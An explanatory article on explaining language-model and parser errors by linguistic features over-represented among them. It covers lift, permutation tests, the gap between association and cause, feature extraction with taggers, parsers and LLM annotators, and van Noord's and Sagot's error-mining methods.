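# Explaining language model errors by over-represented linguistic features, and how such explanations mislead

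## What it means to explain errors by a linguistic feature

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict words. People use such models to answer questions, sort comments, translate, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Developers test a model on texts for which the right answers are already recorded, and error analysis looks for what the model's wrong answers have in common. One kind of error analysis examines the language of the texts. Researchers measure linguistic features such as length, negation or verb tense, find those that are more common where the model fails, and offer them as an explanation, such as "it fails on passives".

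The search only makes sense if errors cluster, and they often do. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran language models on every possible input of tests with replaceable parts, such as the name in a question, and found that the failures were concentrated in a small subset of inputs. A single mistake can also hint at a cluster. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is farther north. It wrongly answered Montreal, and it also got the direction from Ulaanbaatar to Paris wrong. Perhaps the model assumes that colder cities are farther north.

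An *error slice* is a set of examples, like these, that a rule or a clustering program picks out and on which the model's accuracy is low. A *linguistic feature* is a property of a text that one can name and check, such as a negation, a past tense or the depth of the parse tree (the diagram of how its phrases nest). An answer counts as an error when it differs from the *gold label*, the answer that the dataset treats as correct, but gold labels can be wrong. In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022) searched for words that marked the errors of a program that finds names in text. The words they found included "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel". The dataset contained Bible passages in which nobody had labelled any names, so these words marked a real cluster of disagreements caused by the missing labels.

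### One table, read in two directions

Suppose a model judges 1,000 sentences and gets 100 wrong. A feature such as the passive voice occurs in 200 of the sentences, and the model gets 40 of those wrong.

| | Errors | Correct | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| Feature absent | 60 | 740 | 800 | 7.5% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

If we read down the columns, the feature occurs in 40% of the errors and 17.8% of the correct cases (160 of 900). It is *over-represented* among the errors, meaning that it occurs more often in them than in the texts they are compared with. If we read across the rows, the error rate is 20% with the feature and 7.5% without it. The difference of 12.5 percentage points is the *lift*. The lift is positive exactly when the feature is more common among errors than among correct cases.

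"It fails on passives" would still be an unfair summary. The model gets 160 of the 200 passive sentences right (80%), and 60 of its 100 errors are on sentences without a passive. It makes 40 errors on the passives, and at its error rate on the other sentences it would have made 15, so the excess is 25. Even if the passive voice caused the whole excess, fixing that problem would leave 75 errors.

Some lifts are large enough to justify saying that a model "fails" on a feature. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables. The error rate was 65% on questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest, a lift of 57.5 points. Those rates mean that 52 of the 58 errors were on the long-chain questions. If a report only names the over-represented feature, readers can't distinguish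 this case from the one in the table above.

What an over-represented feature shows also depends on the comparison group. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses a clustering program to form error slices, then compares the sentences inside a slice with those outside it. A slice with low accuracy still contains correct predictions, so a feature can be over-represented in the slice even if the model's errors are in sentences without it.

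### Shuffling the table

A *permutation test* checks whether the 40 errors among the 200 passive sentences could be due to chance. We write "error" on 100 of 1,000 cards and "correct" on the rest, shuffle them, and deal one to each sentence. Because the dealing ignores grammar, any link between the passive and the errors is accidental. We count the error cards that land on the 200 passives, then shuffle and deal again many times. The *p-value* is the share of deals that give a difference in error rate at least as large as the real one.

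For a table this simple nobody needs to shuffle, because the chance of exactly $a$ error cards among the 200 sentences has a formula, the hypergeometric distribution, which Repantis and colleagues use for their own exact tests:

$$P(a) = \binom{100}{a}\binom{900}{200-a} \Big/ \binom{1000}{200}$$

The passives are a fifth of the sentences, so on average a shuffle gives them a fifth of the errors, or 20. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically is from that average, is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 800/999}$, or 3.8. Forty is more than five standard deviations above the average. Summing the formula from 40 upwards gives a probability of about one in a million, so 10,000 actual shuffles would almost certainly never produce a count that high.

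It is easy to read too much into a p-value. Etz, in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*, quotes the American Statistical Association's definition of a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model is the blind dealing of cards. Two of the association's six principles, which appear in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), apply directly to error analysis. A p-value does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of an effect.

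Shrinking the table tenfold shows why dataset size matters. The table then has 100 sentences with 10 errors, and the 20 sentences with the feature contain 4 of those errors. Every percentage stays the same, including the lift. But about 11% of shuffles now put four or more errors in those 20 sentences, and few analysts would report that as a finding. In a very large dataset, by contrast, a lift of only half a point can have a tiny p-value.

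Shuffling also treats the sentences as interchangeable. If the 200 passives came from a handful of legal documents that were hard for other reasons, shuffling would understate how often passives cluster among the errors like this. The calculation assumes a single feature chosen in advance, so an analyst who tries dozens has to correct for the number tried.

### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that a model "fails on passives" can mean that errors were more common in passive sentences among the 1,000 tested. It can also mean that this pattern will hold in sentences the model has not yet seen. Or it can mean that the passive voice causes the errors, so that rewriting a sentence in the active, with all else equal, would make the model more likely to get it right. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) makes the same distinctions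 for data analysis in general, calling the three tasks description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which predicts what would happen if something were different.

Counting is enough to check the claim about the sample, but the claim about new data needs new data or a *holdout set*, a part of the dataset that the analyst keeps out of the search and uses only to check its results. In a sample of questions about long documents, Repantis and colleagues found that examples dense in names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest (p = 0.008). That feature was one of 34 candidates. On the holdout examples, the gap was 5 points. The true gap may not be zero, but 36 points is not a reliable estimate of it.

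A pattern can pass the holdout check without establishing the cause, as Repantis and colleagues point out about their own procedure. Passives show why. In an active sentence like "the tiger punched the panther", the grammatical subject does the punching, while in "the tiger was punched by the panther", the subject receives it. A model could plausibly have trouble with that reversal. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined four older models and found that the similarity between their internal representations of two sentences depended on the sentences' grammatical structure, not on whether the same party acted in both. Some individual components of the models did track who did what.

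McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence entails another, that is, guarantees its truth. One of the models was BERT, a Google model that was then the state of the art. BERT got 0% right on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the first sentence is passive and does not entail the second. The passive alone doesn't explain these errors, because BERT got 100% right on passive pairs where the second sentence did follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It also got 0% right on pairs with no passive where the second sentence did not follow, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

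Another rule fits these results much better. BERT tended to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occurred in the first. The training data had encouraged this shortcut, since 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it.

A feature count over the same results would still have made the passive look like the cause of the errors. McCoy and colleagues built this part of their test from ten sentence templates, two of them passive, with 1,000 examples each. Their published accuracies imply that BERT erred on 50% of the passive examples and 43% of the others. The passive is in 22.5% of the errors and 18% of the correct cases. If the errors were shuffled at random among all the examples, about 888 would fall on passive ones, give or take 20, but the real number is 1,000. The passive is therefore over-represented by far more than chance would explain, and it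 would be again in new examples from the same templates. But it is the wrong explanation for the errors, because the mix of other properties in the comparison group confounds the comparison.

Those numbers are old, but BERT still learns the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) retrained BERT in the ordinary way and measured about 10% accuracy on the word-overlap pairs where entailment is the wrong answer. A training method meant to remove shortcuts raised this to about 55%, but the results varied widely between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar scores on the ordinary test and found that their accuracy on the swapped active sentences ranged from 0% to 66%, so "BERT fails on swaps" was true of only some of them. An explanation of errors therefore applies to one trained model, and a retrained copy needs its own check.

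Published work often shifts from association to cause in a single phrase. Hua and colleagues illustrate their method with a slice whose sentences all have a gerund (an "-ing" form that acts as a noun) as subject, and call the gerund "likely to be the reason" for the errors. They test such features with a permutation test, which cannot establish a cause. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) claims in a heading that features such as Sheng, an urban slang that mixes Swahili and English, "drive" mispredictions, but the regression it reports there measures association. *ProbeLLM* (2026) requires the failures in a "failure mode" to share an error mechanism or underlying cause, so anyone who applies the term to a cluster is making a causal claim.

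### Which claim a use needs

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to warn users, or to send risky inputs to a human, needs a feature that predicts errors on new data, even if it doesn't cause them. They must also be able to detect the feature before anyone knows the right answer. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025), for example, predicts errors before the model has answered, based on how low a probability the model assigns to the words of the input.

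However, features that are over-represented among errors often predict them poorly. A warning on every passive in the table above would catch 40 errors and raise 160 false alarms. A common score for such warnings is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5, and the passive alone scores 0.61. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how grammatical gender shifted from Latin to Occitan, used 57 interpretable features to predict errors and reached 0.62. Its plot of the most influential features is titled "What Drives Model Errors?", but at a score of 0.62, most of what separates errors from correct cases lies outside the 57 features.

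Choosing training data also depends mainly on predicting errors. If texts with a certain feature will keep producing errors, collecting and labeling more of them is worthwhile, whatever the cause. Hedderich and colleagues tried this with their name-finding program. They took the 50 strongest word patterns, drew five training sentences for each, and trained the program further on those sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are real with the share of real names it finds, rose from 0.61 to 0.67. Training on randomly drawn sentences raised it only to 0.62.

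Even this use can fail if the developer is wrong about the cause. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues added examples from most of their test categories to BERT's training data. They included passives where the correct answer is non-entailment but held back passives where it is entailment. BERT's accuracy on the held-back passives fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because it had learned to label passives as non-entailment. A developer who believed that the model fails on passives and collected only the passives it got wrong would risk the same result.

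Researchers need to show that the feature causes the errors before they can understand the model or promise that a particular change will fix it. To show this, they have to change the feature and observe what the model does.

### Explaining a group and explaining one prediction

Other explanation methods, such as LIME and Anchors, address the different question of why a model made a particular prediction on a particular text. LIME estimates how changes to the text would alter the model's decision, and Anchors looks for a combination of words that is enough to keep the decision the same. Both run the model repeatedly on altered versions of the text, so they give some evidence of what influences that output. Neither needs a gold label, and both would explain a correct prediction in the same way as an error.

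Over-represented features describe a whole set of errors at once, and an analyst can compute them from a stored list of texts and verdicts without using the model. Hedderich and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the errors of the name-finding program. Anchors took several days on a modern graphics processor and returned about 4,100 distinct patterns, many of them long, redundant and specific to one sentence. Their own method returned 190 patterns in a few hours on ordinary hardware. A person can read 190 patterns in an afternoon, but each pattern only describes where errors are common and doesn't explain any particular error.

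## Turning texts into linguistic features

The table of passives in the previous section relied on knowing which 200 sentences were passive. With thousands of texts and dozens of features, a program has to identify the features. For each text and feature, it returns a number, such as 1 if the text contains a passive and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the analysis uses these numbers instead of the texts.

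Hua and colleagues, who built a benchmark for programs that search for error slices, published a list of 38 features for this purpose. The list has 3 surface features, 16 syntactic ones and 19 that they call pragmatic. A few of the syntactic ones, such as tense, are actually morphological, because they concern the form of single words.

### How a program computes a feature

Surface features are computed mostly by counting. A program splits the text into words and counts them to get its length. To measure word frequency, it looks up each word in a table of counts from a large collection of texts. The analyst chooses the collection and whether to average the frequencies over a sentence or use only that of its rarest word. A sentence of eleven common words and one rare one, such as "perspicacious", looks unusual only by the second measure.

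Morphological features such as tense, case and number come from a *tagger*, a program that learns from hand-labeled sentences to give each word a part of speech and a grammatical form. The tagger has to use context because many forms are ambiguous. For example, "recommended" is a past-tense verb in "you recommended it" and a participle in "it was recommended".

The program needs a parse to extract syntactic features. A *dependency parser* links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the link as subject, object and so on. The program then computes each feature by querying the parse. It can detect the passive voice by looking for a link labeled "passive subject". It can find long-distance dependencies by numbering the words and taking the largest gap between two linked words. Hua and colleagues measure tree depth on the other common kind of parse, the *constituency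 tree* of nested phrases.

Pragmatic features come from other trained classifiers. One rates the sentiment of the sentence, another rates its toxicity, and a name recognizer counts the people, organizations and places mentioned. These classifiers also make mistakes. This is a particular problem when a toxicity score is used to explain the errors of a model that detects toxic comments, because the same words may mislead both.

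Dictionaries can supply features too. Gao, Singh and Mooney (*Towards Automated Error Analysis*, 2022) looked up nouns and verbs in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and added up to four levels of broader terms. A question about a wild bird gets the feature "chordate", the branch of the animal kingdom that includes birds. With these broader terms, they found that RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, did badly on questions that combined "where" with a chordate, although hardly any question contains the word "chordate". They also took features from the correct answers, and those features can't be used to predict errors when the correct answer is unknown.

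### One sentence, 38 values

One of the sentences with which Hua and colleagues illustrate their list comes from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences: "The video which I thought John told us you recommended was really terrific." Annotated by hand, it gets these values:

| Feature | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 | Words, without the full stop |
| Word frequency | Fairly high | Mostly common words; the number depends on the collection |
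| Foreign word | 0 | |
| Tense | Past | "thought", "told", "recommended", "was" |
| Clause attached to a noun | 1 | "which I thought…" describes the video |
| Long-distance dependency | 7 or 11 | Depends on the definition |
| Tree depth | 11 or 5 | Depends on the kind of tree |
| Multiple prepositions | 0 | There are none |
| Negation, reflexive, perfect aspect, passive voice, comparison, quantifier | 0 | |
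| Echo question, how-question, why-question | 0 | |
| Multiple modals, extra "to" after a modal | 0 | No verb like "can" or "must" |
| Sentiment | Positive | "really terrific" |
| Arousal | Excited | "Calm" is defensible |
| Dominance | Neutral | Nobody commands or obeys |
| Gender | Male | Guessed from "John" |
| Number of people | 1 | "I", "us" and "you" are not names |
| Age, nationality, appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, socioeconomic status, sexual orientation | None | |
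| Toxicity | 0 | |
| Organizations, locations, money, date, product, ordinal number | 0 | |

The two syntactic features with double values make this sentence hard. "Which" is the object of "recommended", seven words later, and linguists would call that the long-distance dependency. But Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for annotating many languages in the same way, treats "terrific" as the head of the sentence and "video" as its subject, eleven words earlier. A program that returns the longest link therefore gives 11, the distance to an ordinary subject. It would give the same value to a sentence with an equally long subject and no displaced object.

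Depth also depends on how we parse the sentence. If we bracket every phrase and clause, as the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of parsed English) does, "recommended" lies inside eleven brackets. In the dependency tree, the deepest words are only five links below the top. Hua and colleagues do not name their taggers and parsers, so another team that computed the same 38 features could easily get different numbers.

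### Flags, counts and rates

Some of the 38 features are flags, such as negation, which is either present or absent. Others, such as multiple prepositions, vary by degree. A flag has the same value for a sentence with one negation as for a sentence with three. This may be fine for short sentences but works poorly for long texts, because the flag then partly measures length. If one word in a hundred is a negation, a ten-word sentence has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a hundred-word paragraph has about a 63% chance.

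A raw count depends on length even more directly. If a model does worse on long texts for any reason, nearly every count will be higher among its errors. Dividing by the number of words removes most of this effect but makes the rates for short texts erratic, since a single "not" in a four-word sentence gives a rate of 25 per hundred words. The best denominator also depends on the feature. For passives, the number of verbs makes more sense than the number of words, because only a verb can be passive.

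Hua and colleagues do not say whether they divided their counts, and the choice can matter a lot. Wei, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Syntactic Properties of Seq2seq Output with a Broad Coverage HPSG*, ran about 200,000 machine translations through a hand-built grammar of English and recorded whether it could parse them. They correlated the outcome with simple features of each sentence. One was the log-probability that the translation program gave its own output. This is a sum of negative numbers, one for each word, so it tends to fall as sentences get longer. Its correlation with parsing success was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of words reduced the correlation to 0.09.

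Hua and colleagues report a feature only if its average is higher inside the slice than outside, reasoning that such features usually complicate a sentence. As a result, if a model fails on very short fragments, length cannot appear in the explanation.

### Features the list leaves out

A search can't return a feature that nobody computed, so it may return the nearest one on the list instead. In another set of CoLA sentences, a model wrongly accepted "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on" and "It is Kim whom Sandy relies" as grammatical. Hua and colleagues sensibly explain that the prepositions are wrong. But their list only has a feature for *many* prepositions, and the first sentence contains two while the second has none. Among the listed features, the sentences share a clause introduced by "whom". A program that relied on the list would probably attribute the errors to that clause, even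 though the correct version, "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies", also contains it.

Morphology is the list's largest gap. The list includes tense, perfect aspect and comparison, but not case, grammatical number, person or mood. These omissions matter even in English. Of 60 ungrammatical translations that Wei and colleagues examined by hand, 11 needed only a correction to agreement, either between subject and verb or between a noun and its article or other determiner.

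In languages with more inflection, the missing features carry much of the grammar. The German sentence "Den Hund beißt der Mann" means "The man bites the dog", although the dog comes first. The article "den" marks the dog as the object, and "der" marks the man as the subject. Universal Dependencies has about two dozen morphological features, and each word gets the ones its language marks. "Hund" would carry `Case=Acc`, `Gender=Masc` and `Number=Sing`. With those tags, an analyst can define a feature for "object before subject" and test whether a model mistakes the object for the subject in such sentences.

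The tags can also separate grammatical cases that English merges. *Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts* (2021) points out that the German verb for "read" takes an accusative object, while other verbs require the dative or genitive. A model might handle the common accusative well and fail on the rarer genitive. An English-style list would record all three as a verb with an object.

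Finer distinctions are also useful for syntax. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) uses an inventory that separates passives with a "by" phrase from those without one. It also separates clauses like "the dog that bit me" from clauses like "the dog that I saw", where the dog is the object. The 38-feature list has one feature for each pair. If a model only has trouble when the "by" phrase names the actor, a single passive feature will mix those sentences with easier ones and make the effect look smaller.

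The English Resource Grammar, the hand-built grammar that Wei and colleagues used, is much more detailed still. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) counts 298 types of construction in it, 1,398 classes of words and 100 rules for word forms. But each extra feature is another chance for a coincidence, and rare features have few examples. Zamaraeva and colleagues had only nine datasets when they compared how often people and language models used the grammar's frequent constructions, and no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

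### When the tagger or parser is wrong

Errors in the features affect the results differently depending on which sentences they occur in. Suppose a program misses a fifth of all passives and wrongly flags 5% of other sentences, and these error rates are the same whether or not the language model answered correctly. In the earlier table of 1,000 sentences, it would still flag 200 as passive, but only 160 of them would be. The lift would shrink from 12.5 points to 9.4. Errors like these make a real pattern look weaker than it is, and a small one may disappear.

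If the program makes more mistakes on the texts that the language model also gets wrong, it can make a feature look over-represented among the errors when it isn't. Suppose a fifth of the sentences are passive among both the errors and the correct cases, so the true lift is zero. Half of the 100 errors are on garbled sentences, compared with a tenth of the 900 correct cases. The program finds every passive, but also mislabels as passive 20% of the garbled active sentences and 2% of the clean ones. It then reports a passive in 29% of the errors and 23% of the correct cases. The garbling caused this difference, but the analyst concludes that the language model has trouble with passives.

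Parsers have more trouble with ungrammatical text. *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) describes 5,124 sentences by learners of English, parsed by hand both as written and after correction. A parser trained on standard English found the right head and label for 83% of the words outside grammatical errors but only 75% of those inside them. Accuracy fell more for labels than for heads, which is bad for features that depend on labels, such as voice. The overall effect was smaller, with the parser scoring 2.2 points lower on the original sentences than on the corrected ones, averaged over three ways of training it.

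Machine-written text can be harder to parse. Hashemi and Hwa (2016), in *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences*, compared each parser's analysis of a flawed sentence with its analysis of the corrected version, leaving out links to extra or missing words. For seven parsers trained on the Penn Treebank, the match was about 93% on learners' sentences and between 73% and 78% on machine translations, which needed more corrections. A high match doesn't mean the analysis is correct, since a parser can make the same mistake in both versions.

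These parsers are old, but the problem remains. *CAIT* (2026) reports that Stanza, a popular free parser, makes systematic errors on conversations between children and adults, probably because its training texts were mostly standard written English. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports nine recurring types of error in an audit of Stanza's output on academic text. The researchers corrected the major ones and excluded doubtful cases, which removed 13% of one dataset and 19% of another. Excluding doubtful cases is reasonable, but in error analysis it could hide some of the language model's failures, because the sentences that confuse the parser may be the ones on which the model fails.

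Sometimes no tag is clearly right. In "when you shopping", the learner treebank tags "shopping" as a participle, as written, although the learner needed "shop". In "we where invited", it tags "where" as the verb "were", because "where" is a spelling mistake. Both rules are sensible, but the count of tenses in learners' texts depends on which rule the tagger learned.

The study by Wei and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate the instrument's failures from the model's. They trained a French-to-English translation program only on sentence pairs whose English side the grammar could parse. The grammar then parsed 93.2% of the program's translations. Of all the surface features they tried, length had the strongest correlation with parsing success, at −0.32, so longer translations failed more often. The program may make more grammatical errors in long sentences, but Wei and colleagues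 warn that the grammar itself may be worse at parsing them.

Their own figures support the warning. In 47% of the failures, the parser ran out of time or memory, with a limit of 60 seconds per sentence. Another 8% were technical errors. In the remaining 45%, it searched every possibility and found no parse. Two linguistics students, one of them Wei, then judged 100 translations of fewer than ten words from this group. They found 60 ungrammatical and 35 grammatical, and set five aside. So even a completed search wrongly rejected more than a third of the short sentences they could judge, and the sample included no longer ones.

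The grammar also fails on text written by people. Wei and colleagues started with 2 million sentence pairs and kept the 1.6 million whose English the grammar could parse, so it failed on about a fifth of the English sentences. These came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, so few of them can have been ungrammatical. Coverage has since improved, and Zamaraeva and colleagues report 94% for the 2025 version on reasonably well-edited English.

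### Language models as annotators

Analysts can now skip the tagger and parser and ask a language model whether a sentence contains a given feature. This makes it easy to define new features, including ones like "wrong preposition" that no standard tool provides. The results depend heavily on the model and the task. In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025), human checkers reviewed a sample of learners' dialogues and judged 84.1% of the annotations by OpenAI's GPT-4o correct. Checkers can easily overlook features that the model failed to mark.

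Current models do much better on many tasks. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks, most of which conventional tools handle poorly. The best run made 6 mistakes in sorting 318 adverbial "-ing" clauses into three types. When the researchers checked the disagreements, they found 2 errors and 15 debatable cases among their own gold labels.

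The gains were largest on unusual text. On English letters from 1690 to 1784, with their original spelling, the best models tagged about 97% of words correctly, against 94% for the established tagger CLAWS. On a letter by a poor woman with very irregular spelling, CLAWS tagged 77% correctly and the best run 96%. A tool that works equally well on clean and messy text is less likely to produce false patterns like the passive effect above.

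Models are still less accurate on rare categories. On the letters task, the best score fell from 97% to about 87% when each of the 139 tags counted equally, instead of each word. An analyst who suspects that a rare inflection is causing errors should check that tag's accuracy separately. Small models can also do much worse than large ones. In deciding whether ambiguous Old English nouns were singular or plural, the best model was right 98% of the time and a small one 61%.

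Morphologically rich languages are harder for language models to annotate. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 annotated 1,963 Arabic sentences after seeing ten examples each. They got the part of speech right for 94% to 95% of words, but got it and all 12 morphological features right for only 75% to 78%. Accuracy on each feature could still be high, since 13 independent decisions that are each 98% reliable would all be right only 77% of the time. Both models were worse at parsing. They found the right head and label for only about 65% of words, so a feature like tree depth would be unreliable.

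High scores also depend on the task. Tichý and colleagues gave the models a marked word or phrase and asked for its category. An analyst of errors usually starts with plain text and needs to know whether it contains a feature such as a relative clause. *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this harder task, asking models to find nouns, verbs and clauses in a text, and reported poor results for models from 2023 and 2024. Scores for categorizing marked phrases, like those in the newer benchmark, don't show how much models have improved at finding features in plain text.

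Cost may determine how to annotate large datasets. Tichý and colleagues estimate prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per judgment, depending on the model. Annotating 10,000 sentences for 38 features, with one request per feature per sentence, would cost between about $8 and $106,000.

A more serious worry is that the annotator may resemble the model under study. In the Old English task, models from the same family mostly gave similar answers. If one model misreads a certain kind of sentence, another from the same family may misread it too and tag it wrongly. This produces the link between feature errors and model errors that creates false patterns. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a similar risk. The study used one GPT model to write sentences and another to parse them, and a reviewer pointed out that the shared family could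 inflate the apparent success of the parsing. Passives caused trouble there too, as both parsers in the study treated them inconsistently.

An analyst can check a suspicious feature for this problem by reading a few dozen sentences from each cell of the table: errors with the feature, errors without it, and correct cases with and without it. If the annotations are wrong more often among the errors than among the correct cases, the analyst needs to recalculate the lift from corrected labels before trying to explain it.

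## Error mining: finding the words that mark a parser's failures

The search for words that mark errors began with parsers whose grammars and dictionaries linguists had written by hand. Such a parser fails when a sentence contains a word or construction that its grammar or dictionary omits or describes incorrectly, and its developers need to know which one. They can write test sentences only for problems they anticipate. Hand-parsed text would reveal others, but there is little of it, and most words and constructions are rare. Unparsed text is plentiful, and failures in it are easy to spot because the parser finds no analysis that covers the whole sentence.

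In *Error Mining for Wide-Coverage Grammar Engineering*, van Noord (2004) used such text to look for words whose sentences fail unusually often. He ran Alpino, a parser for Dutch, on 2,927,016 newspaper sentences of at most 20 words. Alpino found a full analysis for 91.4% of them, a share called the parser's *coverage*.

### Parsability

The *parsability* of a word $w$ is the share of its sentences that parse:

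$$R(w) = \frac{C(w \mid \text{OK})}{C(w)}$$

Here $C(w)$ is the number of sentences that contain the word $w$, and $C(w \mid \text{OK})$ is the number of those that parse. Parsability is therefore one minus the error rate on sentences with the word. A harmless word should have a parsability close to the coverage, about 0.91, while a word that always makes the parser fail has a parsability of 0.

Rare words can score 0 by chance. Because 8.6% of sentences fail, a harmless word that occurs in only one sentence has an 8.6% chance of scoring 0. Van Noord therefore ignored words that occurred in fewer than five failed sentences. If failures were independent, a harmless word that occurred in five sentences would score 0 in only about one case in 200,000. But many of the lowest scores came from chess diagrams, television listings and similar texts, in which many sentences share the same odd format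 and fail together.

Some failures are linked to a sequence of words, not to any single word in it. The Dutch word "via" means the same as in English, and its parsability was above 90%. But the parser failed on "via via", which means "by a complicated route", so that sequence had a parsability of 0. Van Noord therefore computed parsability for word sequences of any length. He kept a longer sequence only if its parsability was lower than that of every shorter sequence inside it. This rule keeps "via via" but drops any longer sequence that contains it, because parsability cannot be lower than 0.

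The resulting list had 64,998 entries, sorted by parsability. These examples show how varied the problems were:

| Sequence | Parsability | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "de kaft" (the cover) | 0.27 | The dictionary gave the noun the wrong gender |
| "aan te klikken" (to click on) | 0.08 | The dictionary lacked this fairly new verb |
| "Wij Nederlanders" (we Dutch) | 0.06 | The grammar had no rule for a pronoun followed by such a noun |
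| ", roept" (", yells") at the start of a sentence | 0.00 | The program that splits text into sentences had cut "You are crazy!, yells Franca" in two |

A developer still has to work out the problem from the sequence. The two-word sequence "Wij Nederlanders" led van Noord to a missing grammar rule that also affects other pronouns and nouns. Some entries, such as misspellings and phrases in English, French or German, were not the parser's fault.

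The list is also repetitive. Overlapping fragments of one Dutch proverb, "Beter ten halve gekeerd dan ten hele gedwaald" (better to turn back halfway than to go all the way wrong), fill ten rows. The rule for longer sequences doesn't prevent this, because it compares a sequence only with its own parts. Later methods based on data compression reduce such repetition by choosing a small set of patterns jointly.

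### What the repairs achieved

Van Noord and his colleagues used the list to correct the dictionary, the grammar and the sentence splitter. By January 2004, coverage had risen to between 95.0% and 95.7%, depending on the newspaper, so the share of failed sentences had fallen by almost half. Two of the five collections in the second test were new and served as a holdout set, and coverage on them was just as high, at 95.5% and 95.1%.

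A developer can raise coverage by loosening the grammar until it accepts almost anything. To check for this, van Noord measured accuracy on hand-parsed sentences, and it rose over the year to May 2004. He had improved other parts of the parser too, so the rise shows only that coverage improved without reducing accuracy.

Parsability cannot identify sentences that the parser analyzes completely but wrongly. Van Noord tried counting a parse as a failure if the parser's statistical model rated it as implausible. The new list mostly pointed to elliptical sentences, which leave out words. The model gave low scores to the rules for ellipsis so that the parser would use them only as a last resort. The scores were therefore a poor indicator of whether the parse was right.

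### Harmless words next to guilty ones

Suppose the parser fails on every sentence with "de kaft", and many of those sentences also contain "boek" (book). The parsability of "boek" will then be low even though its dictionary entry is correct, because "de kaft" is a confounder. If 30 of the 100 sentences with "boek" also contain "de kaft" and the other 70 parse at the usual rate, the parsability of "boek" will be about 0.64. A larger collection of text would make this estimate more precise, but "boek" would still look like a source of errors.

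Sagot and de la Clergerie (2006), in *Error mining in parsing results*, dealt with it by treating each failed sentence as a puzzle with one culprit. Their method gives every failed sentence one unit of blame and divides it among the words:

1. At first, each word in a failed sentence gets an equal share. Words in sentences that parse get zero.
2. The *suspicion* of a word is its average share over all its occurrences, including those in sentences that parse.
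3. The method divides the blame in each failed sentence again, this time in proportion to the words' suspicions. It then returns to step 2.

As formulas, with $O_f$ for the occurrences of a word $f$ and $b_o$ for the blame on occurrence $o$, the two repeated steps are:

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|O_f|}\sum_{o \in O_f} b_o \qquad\qquad b_o = \frac{S_{f(o)}}{\sum_{o'} S_{f(o')}}$$

The second formula applies only to failed sentences and sums over all the words in the sentence. $S_{f(o)}$ is the suspicion of the word at $o$.

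For example, suppose a parser fails on "x y" and "x z" but parses "y". At first, each word in the two failed sentences gets a blame of 0.50. The words x and z both average 0.50, but y averages 0.25 because it gets no blame in the sentence that parses. The method then divides the blame for each failed sentence in proportion to these averages. In "x y", x gets two thirds and y gets one third, while in "x z" each word still gets half. The average for x rises to (0.67 + 0.50)/2, or 0.58.

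| Round | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The successful sentence lowers the suspicion of y. This raises the suspicion of x, which lowers that of z. With more rounds, the suspicion of x approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The simple failure ratio is 1 for both x and z, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Sagot and de la Clergerie tested the method on two French parsers with the same dictionary but different grammars. One, SXLFG, parsed only 60.7% of 567,039 sentences from the newspaper *Le Monde diplomatique*. They could not prove that the scores always settle, but after 50 rounds the top 1,000 were barely changing. They ranked words by suspicion multiplied by the logarithm of frequency, to keep rare words from filling the top of the list.

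The top ten words and symbols all pointed to real problems. The fourth was "privées" (French for "private"), which the dictionary did not list as an adjective. The parser failed on 87% of the sentences containing "privées", but the word's suspicion was only 39%, because the method attributed more than half of those failures to other words.

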